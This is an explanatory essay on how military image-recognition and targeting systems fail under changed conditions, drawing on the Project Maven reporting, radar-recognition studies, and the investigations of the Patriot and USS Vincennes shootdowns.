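Statisticians call a change in the conditions "covariate shift" and a change in the share of targets "label shift". They use "concept shift" when the same image comes to mean something else. For example, a make of pick-up truck that only farmers drove last month may now carry enemy rockets under a tarpaulin. Better image recognition can't solve concept shift, since the images from before and after the change may be identical.

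### What 300 clean trials establish

If a system has no failures in 300 independent trials, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. A system that failed 1% of the time would have only a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing all 300.

That conclusion holds only for the mix of conditions in the trials. If 270 of them took place in desert and 30 in snow, only the 30 are evidence about snow, and 30 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%. If none took place in snow, the trials put no upper limit on the failure rate there.

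The trials must also be independent, and images often aren't. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, warns that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, so randomly splitting a collection puts almost the same picture in both the training and test sets. Similarly, 300 video frames from one pass over a parked tank are closer to one trial than to 300.

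### High confidence in wrong answers

Many recognition programs attach a confidence score to each answer, and it might seem that an operator could simply ignore answers with low scores. The way these programs usually compute the score shows why this can fail. The network gives each class it knows a raw score, z, and converts the raw scores into percentages:

confidence in class i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

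Suppose an image-recognition program gives raw scores of 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", which convert to 94% confidence in "tank". If the camera passes over a combine harvester, which appeared in none of the training images, and its long unloading pipe produces the same scores as a gun barrel, the program will report a tank with 94% confidence. The percentages have to add up to 100 across the known classes, so the program will assign an unknown object to one of those classes unless engineers have added a way to answer "none of these".

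Engineers can adjust a system's confidence scores so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But they base this adjustment on the data they have, so it may not carry over to a new environment either.

The US Air Force had this problem in a trial that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time on the new data, although its confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the choice of training data.

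The 90% was the program's estimate of its own accuracy, so the trial doesn't show a drop in accuracy from 90% to 25%. Simpson said only that the program had performed well under perfect conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so his account can't establish which change made the program perform worse. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of cameras that look for drones, avoids this ambiguity by re-rendering the same synthetic video in different seasons and weather. The scene, the camera position and the drone's path stayed fixed, so any change in performance must come from the season or weather.

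### Maven in the desert, the tropics and the snow

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and its targeting software has since spread to every US combatant command. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow (relayed in York 2024, *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*). *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises the same reporting, adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

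In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a book on the project, described how its algorithms performed in different regions. The early video came largely from the Middle East, because American drones were flying there. Once the algorithms worked well enough in the desert, the military tried them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. Accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks, pick out objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off. Because of that last failure, commanders couldn't use them to assess what a strike had achieved.

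These figures fit the mechanism well, but they come from journalists' accounts of internal tests. The accounts give no false-alarm rates, so readers can't tell what share of Maven's detections were right. They also give no figure for human analysts in snow, who presumably did worse there too. Manson said the Maven team had trouble judging the algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance.

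### Marines under a cardboard box

A detection system may also fail when people deliberately try to evade it. In the Squad X program, run by the Pentagon's research arm, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system meant to detect approaching people, so that engineers could train it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. The system detected none of the eight, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, which draws on Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*.

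The Marines had an advantage that most enemies lack, because they had watched the system's training for a week and supplied the data. The system was also an early prototype. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and a DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that detection exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment. Even so, the tricks were cheap, and people thought of them within a day.

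Soldiers still look for such tricks. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026) described Russian army trucks painted in zebra stripes to defeat recognition software. Todd Humphreys of the lab explained that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. It would take a controlled comparison of striped and plain trucks to establish how well the paint works.

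### What radar images reveal about the causes

The best measurements of how well test results carry over come from work on synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from the echoes received by a moving radar and works at night and through cloud. Researchers have long distinguished "standard operating conditions", in which training and test images are alike, from "extended operating conditions", in which something important differs. For decades most researchers used MSTAR, a 1990s American collection of images of ten military vehicles.

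A common extended test changes the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, methods trained at 17° averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30° but 76.32% at 45°. They had to distinguish only three vehicles, so guessing would have scored about 33%.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the test harder with *ATRNet-STAR*, a newer collection of images taken from the air, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. They ran ten recognition methods on the images. This table gives the accuracy of the best method in each test.

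| Difference between training and test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random division) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization (orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test) | 43.1% |
| Scene (open ground in training; town, factory and woodland in the test) | 33.6% |
| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0% |

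The worst method scored 12.9% on new scenes, compared with 2.5% for random guessing, so even that method had learned something that carried over. The 96.4% is probably a little too high, because dividing the data at random puts near-duplicates of training examples in the test set. Even so, the losses differ so much that the phrase "tested in varied conditions" is almost uninformative. A system that copes with a new frequency band may fail at a new angle, and people who write limits of use need to know which differences matter.

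To find out why new scenes reduce accuracy so much, Shaya blanked out parts of each image. On MSTAR, a network given whole images scored 99.1%. With everything blanked out except a thin frame of background, a network trained on what remained still scored 73.3%, against 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle type differed enough in that collection for a network to identify the type from it. On the newer collection, a network trained on background alone scored 63.3%.

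This shortcut helps when a network is tested on the same ground it was trained on, but hurts elsewhere. When Shaya trained a network on the two open scenes of the newer collection, it scored 96.8% on held-out images from those scenes and 22.8% on the three other scenes. Blanking out the background in both training and test images raised the score on the new scenes to 30.8%. The background was therefore causing some of the errors there, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 percentage points lost. Buildings and trees also hide parts of a vehicle and add their own echoes, and blanking out the area around the vehicle can't undo these effects.

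A reference library that shows only some vehicle types from a given angle can be worse than one with no images from that angle. Shaya trained networks on images of 40 vehicle types. For 30 types, these included images at the angle used in the test, while for the other ten the nearest images were 45° away. Accuracy on those ten was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had images at the test angle. The networks misidentified 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the other 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to associate the test angle with the 30 types. He describes the results as confident misidentifications, but the experiment recorded only which names the networks chose, not how confident they were.

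An operator would have trouble noticing this gap because the same networks correctly named 69% of the images of the other 30 types. If the missing types were local civilian lorries and the library contained mostly military ones, the errors would tend to lead to attacks on civilians.

### Where performance stood in 2026

Performance drops similarly with other sensors. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports on detectors that find drones by their heat and were trained on one collection of images, then tested on others. For one collection, 3% of detections were false when the training and test images came from the same source, and 76% were false when they came from different sources. The detectors consistently mistook aircraft for drones. Some of the apparent failures come from flaws in the test material, which includes misplaced labels and drones hidden behind on-screen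 text.

The losses also depended on the direction of the move. Detectors trained on the collection that was hardest for detectors trained elsewhere did fairly well on two of the others, but most detectors trained on those two failed almost completely on the hardest one. Success in moving from one environment to another is therefore weak evidence that a move in the opposite direction would succeed.

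Infrared cameras work in the dark, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists other differences that still degrade detectors, including altitude, viewpoint, weather and sensor. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) adds street layouts and local vehicle types.

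A test can also measure an easier task than the one a weapon must perform. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated widely available models on new, military-relevant images, and merged cars, buses, tanks and trucks into a single "vehicle" class. That is a sensible way to test whether models trained on civilian pictures can detect vehicles at all, but a perfect score would not show whether they can tell a tank from a bus, which the rule of distinction requires.

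In *Sensing the Threat*, Shelby Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, takes a more favourable view of the technology, calling computer vision mature and blaming institutions for using too little of it. Sensors produce more imagery than analysts can look at, so a program that detects change across a wide area is useful even if it makes many mistakes, provided people check its results.

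The disagreement is partly about the task. Pierson writes that an analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, while targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. She adds that models trained on fixed datasets quickly go out of date as opponents change their equipment, and that approval procedures make this worse by freezing the model once it is approved. She makes a strong case for using computer vision widely in warning and monitoring, but her argument gives much less support to a weapon that acts on a single match that no one has checked.

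The low scores are also limited evidence. Telling apart 40 civilian vehicle models, some of them similar cars, is harder than telling a tank from a lorry, and armed forces have images and methods that they don't publish. The public tests show how far scores can fall and why, but they don't give the error rate of any particular weapon.

### Language models and planning tools

Militaries have quickly begun using large language models, which produce text and can work through many documents at once, and the available figures mostly measure speed. In a 2025 US Air Force exercise called DASH-2, staff and AI tools each planned strikes on a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, which reposts part of a Breaking Defense report, says people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in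 about eight seconds, but not all of the tools' plans would have worked. The time saved depends on how long people take to find the plans that won't work. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports mixed results ("hallucinations" are plausible but false statements).

Maven has changed as well. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people's ability to cross-check the results was quietly eroding. If one person reviewed every target around the clock, the time for each would fall from 86 seconds to 17. If 5% of the targets were wrong, errors would rise from 50 a day to 250 with no change in accuracy.

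None of these figures shows how accuracy varies with the setting, which a commander would need to know to set limits. Such figures are harder to produce for plans than for images. There is a right answer to whether a picture shows a truck, whereas experts may disagree about a plan until someone tries it. The conditions to test also include the enemy's strength, the weapons available and the wording of the request. Richard and colleagues' finding that existing test methods can't support broad claims about command software applies here, as does their suggestion to make narrower claims.

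### What wider data and retraining recover

Collecting images where the system will work is the remedy with the most evidence. Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, trained networks at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on unlabelled radar images so that they learned general features before learning vehicle names. One network trained on about 110,000 of these images, and another trained on those plus about 68,000 from Liu and colleagues' collection. Both then learned the names from labelled images of the open scenes. On the other scenes, the first scored 27.1% and the second 47.6%. Both scored 98% or more when training and test conditions matched.

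The extra images therefore recovered less than a third of the loss. They came from all five scenes, including the ones in the test, and because both divisions draw on the same images, they probably included many of the test images, without their labels. The gain is realistic for a force that can fly over the battlefield and gather pictures beforehand, but it is little evidence of what a force arriving somewhere for the first time could expect.

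More varied training images don't always improve accuracy. Shaya held the number of training images constant and varied the angles. Average accuracy was about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°, and adding more angles didn't raise it. When the test angle was 45°, training only on images from 30° gave 71.0% accuracy, while an even split between 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because half the images came from the less useful 15° angle. Extra angles might help with a much larger collection, but a force with a small budget should spend it on images from the conditions it expects.

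Retraining after a failure also works, but it takes time. When Maven's detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%, the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road towards Kyiv and had the companies retrain their algorithms. Scores began to recover, Manson told The Wire China, but an army may need the software most in the opening days of a war. In 2023 the American military began collecting images of Chinese ships to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. It has shown that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but accuracy is still lower than desired, and on a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of sea spray can disrupt tracking.

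Some adaptation methods need fewer labels from the new environment. Fang and colleagues adapted detectors of vehicles in aerial images to new areas with only limited labelling there. The adapted detectors scored 4% to 23% higher on a standard detection measure than detectors trained only on the original area.

Where real pictures are scarce, as they are for Chinese and Russian missiles, engineers can generate artificial ones. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) reports gains from this, using prompts for snow, dust storms, mud and blurred footage. But artificial images still differ from real ones. In Inkawhich's experiments, the best network trained only on simulated radar images of MSTAR's ten vehicles scored 89% on real images, compared with more than 99% for networks trained on real images. Simulation also covers only the conditions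 its designers thought of.

### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

A system that can't perform well everywhere might still detect when an input is unlike its training data and pass it to a person. Engineers can reject answers with low confidence, although this would have done little in the Air Force trial. They can also measure how far a network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images, or train several networks and check whether they disagree.

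Methods that detect unusual inputs can miss dangerous ones that look ordinary. A zebra-striped truck might well trigger a warning, but a person hiding in a cardboard box probably wouldn't, because boxes are common and the system has no reason to link them with people. Good decoys are also designed to look familiar. A change in the share of targets doesn't produce unusual images, so someone has to monitor the number of alarms instead.

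Shaya proposes checking the radar's viewing angle, which the aircraft records without relying on the content of the image. Software can compare this angle with those in the library for each type of vehicle the image might show, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. He has not tested the rule, but it doesn't require a better network, and painting a truck won't defeat it. The same approach could cover other conditions that a force can measure independently, such as snow on the ground or the camera model.

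Flagging images for people to check can create a lot of work. In the invented example of the tank-finding program in winter, 70% of images show snow or cover and the overall error rate is 43.5%. If a warning system flagged 80% of the images with snow or cover and mistakenly flagged 5% of the clear ones, analysts would have to examine 57.5% of all images. If, within each condition, the system was equally likely to flag the program's right and wrong answers, the program would still have an error rate of about 23% on the images left to it, because a fifth of the images with snow or cover would not be flagged. A weapon that has lost its communications link can't refer images to an analyst, so it would have to abandon more than half of its possible attacks and would still be wrong in nearly a quarter of the remaining cases.

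## What investigations of the Patriot and USS Vincennes shootdowns found

A test measures a system by itself, but in war, whether the system's errors harm anyone usually also depends on crews, radio links and standing orders. Official investigators have examined how these factors combined in shootdowns by two American air-defence systems. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In each case the crew mistakenly believed they faced an air attack.

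### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them with software and fires missiles to intercept them. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

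The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what a Royal Air Force board of inquiry found. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. It appeared on the Patriot crew's display as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

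The Patriot software classified missiles by flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending jet met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a US spokeswoman listed the weapons Iraq had fired at coalition forces and Kuwait, and none were anti-radiation missiles.

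Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, an encrypted one called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure. Ground staff had checked it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But some power failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen didn't know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded, and the board judged that this had made the accident more likely.

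The battery may have lacked those codes because it had poor communications. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. So they couldn't see the wider air picture, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. Planners had also written the procedures for returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were and how far they could fire.

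If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise generic threats, but not Iraqi ones or false alarms. The American investigators found the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

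### The F/A-18

Patriot missiles shot down the second aircraft on 2 April as it returned to its carrier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The US military took more than 20 months to release its findings, Thomas Ricks reported in the Washington Post article *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military's published summary blamed two batteries for mistaking the jet for an Iraqi missile and said that soldiers had violated launch procedures. The summary didn't explain why the batteries had made the mistake or which procedures the soldiers had broken.

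Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives a fuller and somewhat different account, based partly on correspondence with John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory. After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic engagements. One battery then displayed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but it was in auto-fire mode, so it fired. It remains unclear why the interceptor hit the F/A-18, though its seeker may have locked on to the jet because the jet was nearby.

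In the official version, the batteries misidentified a real aircraft, so better IFF might have saved it. According to Scharre, the software was reacting to a false track, which can't answer an IFF query however well the equipment works. False tracks did appear during the war. In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit described operators wondering whether the missiles on their screens were real. According to the same article, an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had targeted him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. Scharre writes that the attack destroyed the battery's radar but killed nobody.

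### Forty-one thousand flights and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for the war in Iraq. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which a battery would need under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of war, about 60 Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, and did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

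The deployment succeeded as a missile defence. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no attacking ballistic missile did any damage. But two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, a rate that Army investigators called "unacceptable", according to Scharre.

That share was high because there were so few real targets, as with the vehicle detector in the previous section. Wrong engagements were rare relative to the number of flights, at one in 20,500, but two accidents are too few to estimate this rate precisely. If such accidents occur independently, the data are consistent with anything from about one in 5,700 flights to one in 170,000. Flights are also an imperfect measure of exposure because some passed several batteries and others passed none. The Defense Science Board put the number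 of possible encounters between Patriot units and friendly aircraft in the millions.

The published inquiries don't report how often Patriot software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile without anyone firing. If the software made this error 200 times during the war, including the two that led to shootdowns, crews and later reclassification prevented 99% of the possible shootdowns. If it made the error only three times, they prevented a third. Anyone deciding how much to rely on human approval would need to know which figure is closer, but investigators can't determine that by starting from the accidents.

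The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. This would have suited Iraq, where most tracks were friendly. Under heavy missile attack, however, the extra seconds operators take to decide could lead to deaths. The board expected future wars to combine missile attacks with crowded skies, so crews would need to know when to switch between closer operator control and more automatic operation.

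### The Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft and missiles at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and his superiors' comments. One superior, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Persian Gulf because Iran had Silkworm anti-ship missiles. These could reach a ship within seconds of launch, and Aegis was the Navy's best defence against them.

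The Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones mainly for the open ocean. Eighteen commercial air routes crossed the Gulf, covering at least half its navigable water, and more than 1,700 airline flights passed through a single control centre in one week that July. The airport at Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, served both airliners and fighters.

Operating near the coast also removed much of the warning time that a long-range radar provides. An aircraft approaching at 380 knots takes 30 minutes to get from 200 nautical miles away to 10. The Vincennes first detected Iran Air Flight 655 at 47 nautical miles, just after take-off, and fired about seven minutes later, when the aircraft was 10 nautical miles away.

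On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Investigators later used the ship's data tapes to compare what its system recorded with what the crew said and did.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New aircraft at 47 nautical miles, sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
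| 06:50 | Climbing through about 6,000 feet, same code | An operator reported a military code, and others began calling it an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet | An officer called out that it might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | Climbing through 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain, Will Rogers, held fire although he had permission to engage |
| 06:53 | Climbing from 11,000 to 12,000 feet | An operator began reporting that it was descending |
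| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | The ship fired two missiles |

The military code was probably a real signal from another aircraft, which an operator wrongly attributed to the airliner. He had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas, but the area in which his IFF equipment checked for replies did not move with it. For almost 90 seconds, that area stayed near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

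The altitude error is harder to explain, because the ship's radio warnings to the aircraft gave altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, which matched the recorded climb. Once the airliner came within about 15 miles, however, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which was falling. Two Navy medical specialists thought that stress had led him to distort the data to fit an attack he already expected. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

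Rogers depended on these spoken reports. The large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude, and he was using his own display to follow the gunboats. His chief adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking the readout directly in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots to aim another had thrown books and loose equipment across the room.

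The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that the correct altitude alone would have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack.

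According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor, when it was actually climbing inside the corridor. The ship had reported the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty attributed one crew member's memory of that figure to the falling wreckage, which passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit. Several witnesses agreed that the aircraft had been descending, and investigators relied on the tapes to establish that it had not.

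The American frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also tracked the airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it wouldn't pass close to his ship and gave off no radar signals typical of a fighter. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight. So it was possible to judge the aircraft correctly with the information available at sea that morning. But the airliner wasn't heading for the Sides, which also wasn't fighting gunboats, so its crew might not have held fire in the Vincennes's position.

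The Vincennes's crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. In the preceding month US ships had made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But that record could mislead a crew, because ships mainly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. Ten airline flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that Sunday, and it would have been a better initial assumption that one of them would run late.

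### Separating the causes

The causes of the two best-documented accidents fall under similar headings.

| | Tornado | Iran Air Flight 655 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Some IFF failures gave no cockpit warning | Large screens didn't show altitude, and the IFF search area didn't follow the selected aircraft |
| Settings for the region | Missile criteria were worldwide rather than Iraqi | A directive labelled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" |
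| Communications | No full link to headquarters, no Mode 1 codes | Too few radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to civilian controllers at once |
| Training | Little practice with false alarms | The ship missed two Gulf exercises because it deployed early |
| Time | About one minute to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first awareness of a threat to his decision |

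Poor settings are among the easiest of these problems to correct, because nobody has to build anything. Soon after the accident, Crist ordered a correction to the directive on tracks from Iran. Under a default label of "assumed enemy", an aircraft remains a suspect until someone finds evidence to clear it. Crowe argued that the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy even without the F-14 mistake, and that the crew would probably have acted no differently, which would mean the default label did more harm than the misread code.

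The evidence on training is mixed. The Navy gave the Vincennes only five days' notice of its deployment. But the crew had practised with simulated Silkworm attacks, and in one exercise in the Philippines they had to pick out attacking aircraft from normal air traffic. Fogarty judged the ship adequately trained, apart from one inexperienced officer in an air-defence post. He still recommended exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners, which suggests he thought the existing practice was too easy.

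Time pressure made the other problems worse. An operator with a minute to decide can read an altitude from a screen, but may not have time to find out from another headquarters which aircraft are due home. Rogers also had to divide his few minutes between the airliner and the gunboats.

Some analysts conclude from the Vincennes shootdown that crews need more automation, but the case is much stronger for better displays than for automatic firing. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, attributes the shootdown to the overload of human commanders and argues that software that combined and processed the data better might have prevented it. A display that marks an aircraft as climbing, which Crowe recommended, could plausibly have done so. With automatic firing, software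 would have read the altitude correctly, but someone would still have had to write the criteria for an attack, and the Tornado met Patriot criteria that were too broad.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads to the next part before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaking seal led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown that it was closed. Operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find another that was stuck open.

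Scharre applies this to weapons, arguing that better design, testing and training make accidents rarer but can't eliminate them, because nobody can foresee every interaction among a system, its crew and its surroundings. An enemy looking for weaknesses adds more unforeseen interactions. For systems whose accidents could be catastrophic, Perrow advised accepting the risk, shutting the systems down or radically redesigning them.

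Part of this argument depends only on the error rate and the number of flights. At one wrong engagement per 20,500 flights, the chance of at least one in 41,000 flights is about 86%. A system ten times as reliable would still have an 18% chance. The same calculation applies to simple systems, so it supports limiting exposure, for example by routing aircraft away from batteries, whether or not Perrow is right about complexity.

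The Tornado shootdown is only moderate evidence for the rest of the argument. Three safeguards failed together: the software's classification, the IFF and the human operator. Scharre describes them as independent, but the missing IFF reply was one of the features the software used to classify the Tornado, and the crew had learned to trust the classification. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times will all fail together once in a million times, but if the first failure always causes the other two, all three will fail together once in 100 times.

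Engineers could have seen that dependence in advance, and the military could have acted on earlier warnings about some of the other faults. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Scharre adds that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory better, if Scharre's account is correct. After the first accident, crews put their batteries on standby as a precaution. This added a step, bringing the system to "ready", which in auto-fire mode worked as an order to fire, so the precaution contributed to the next accident. The stray code on the Vincennes is similar, since it required a particular console setting, unusual weather and probably a parked aircraft.

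The main reply to Perrow comes from research on "high-reliability organisations". In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electric power operations, which had few serious accidents despite fast and dangerous work. They credited overlapping checks, constant practice and letting people of any rank act on a danger they see. People in such organisations also report their own mistakes, so others can learn from near misses.

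Several of these habits were missing before the shootdowns. A second person checking the altitude on the Vincennes might have stopped the false report, and an organisation that acted on its exercise results would have repaired Mode 4. However, the political scientist Scott Sagan studied false alarms and near accidents in the US nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that even this safety-conscious organisation had come closer to disaster than its record suggested, and that added safeguards had sometimes caused these incidents.

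High-reliability methods work best where people do the real task often and soon see the results, as carrier crews do when they land aircraft day after day. The Patriot force made only 11 engagements in the whole war, so most of its units probably never fired, and the Vincennes had never been in combat before 3 July. Training can't prepare crews for failures caused by interactions that nobody has seen, so forces have to rely on limits that keep the damage small, such as a restricted firing sector or a pause after each engagement.

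Scharre argues that human operators helped in 2003 because, although they didn't prevent the first mistakes, they could stop the system once they realised what had happened. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing at every descending aircraft whose IFF had failed. This seems right for the Tornado, but the crew needed someone to tell them what they had hit, because the system could not detect that it had destroyed a friendly aircraft.

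### The moral crumple zone

Blaming the person at the console may be unfair if some failures begin with the design. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, even when the operator had little real control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples included Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

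The three inquiries support this charge to different degrees. It fits the F/A-18 case as the public knew it, since the public summary reported that soldiers had broken procedures but didn't explain why the batteries had made their mistake. According to Ricks, White's father, a former combat pilot, told the press he did not hold the soldiers responsible. If Scharre's account is right, a mode that turned a preparatory step into a launch deserves much of the blame.

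In his investigation of the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent because it had "functioned as designed", but he also recommended reassessing its large screens so that they could show altitude and looking into an IFF search area that followed the selected aircraft. Calling the equipment sound and the crew mistaken made it easy to overlook how the design had contributed to the crew's mistakes. Fogarty nevertheless recommended no disciplinary action. Crist issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-defence adviser, which Crowe recommended withdrawing. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle.

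The Tornado inquiry comes closest to a counterexample. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the missile criteria, the rules of engagement and the aircraft's route, and Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Spreading responsibility this widely is fairer to the Patriot crew, but when eight factors contributed and nobody was negligent, each office can regard its own share as minor.

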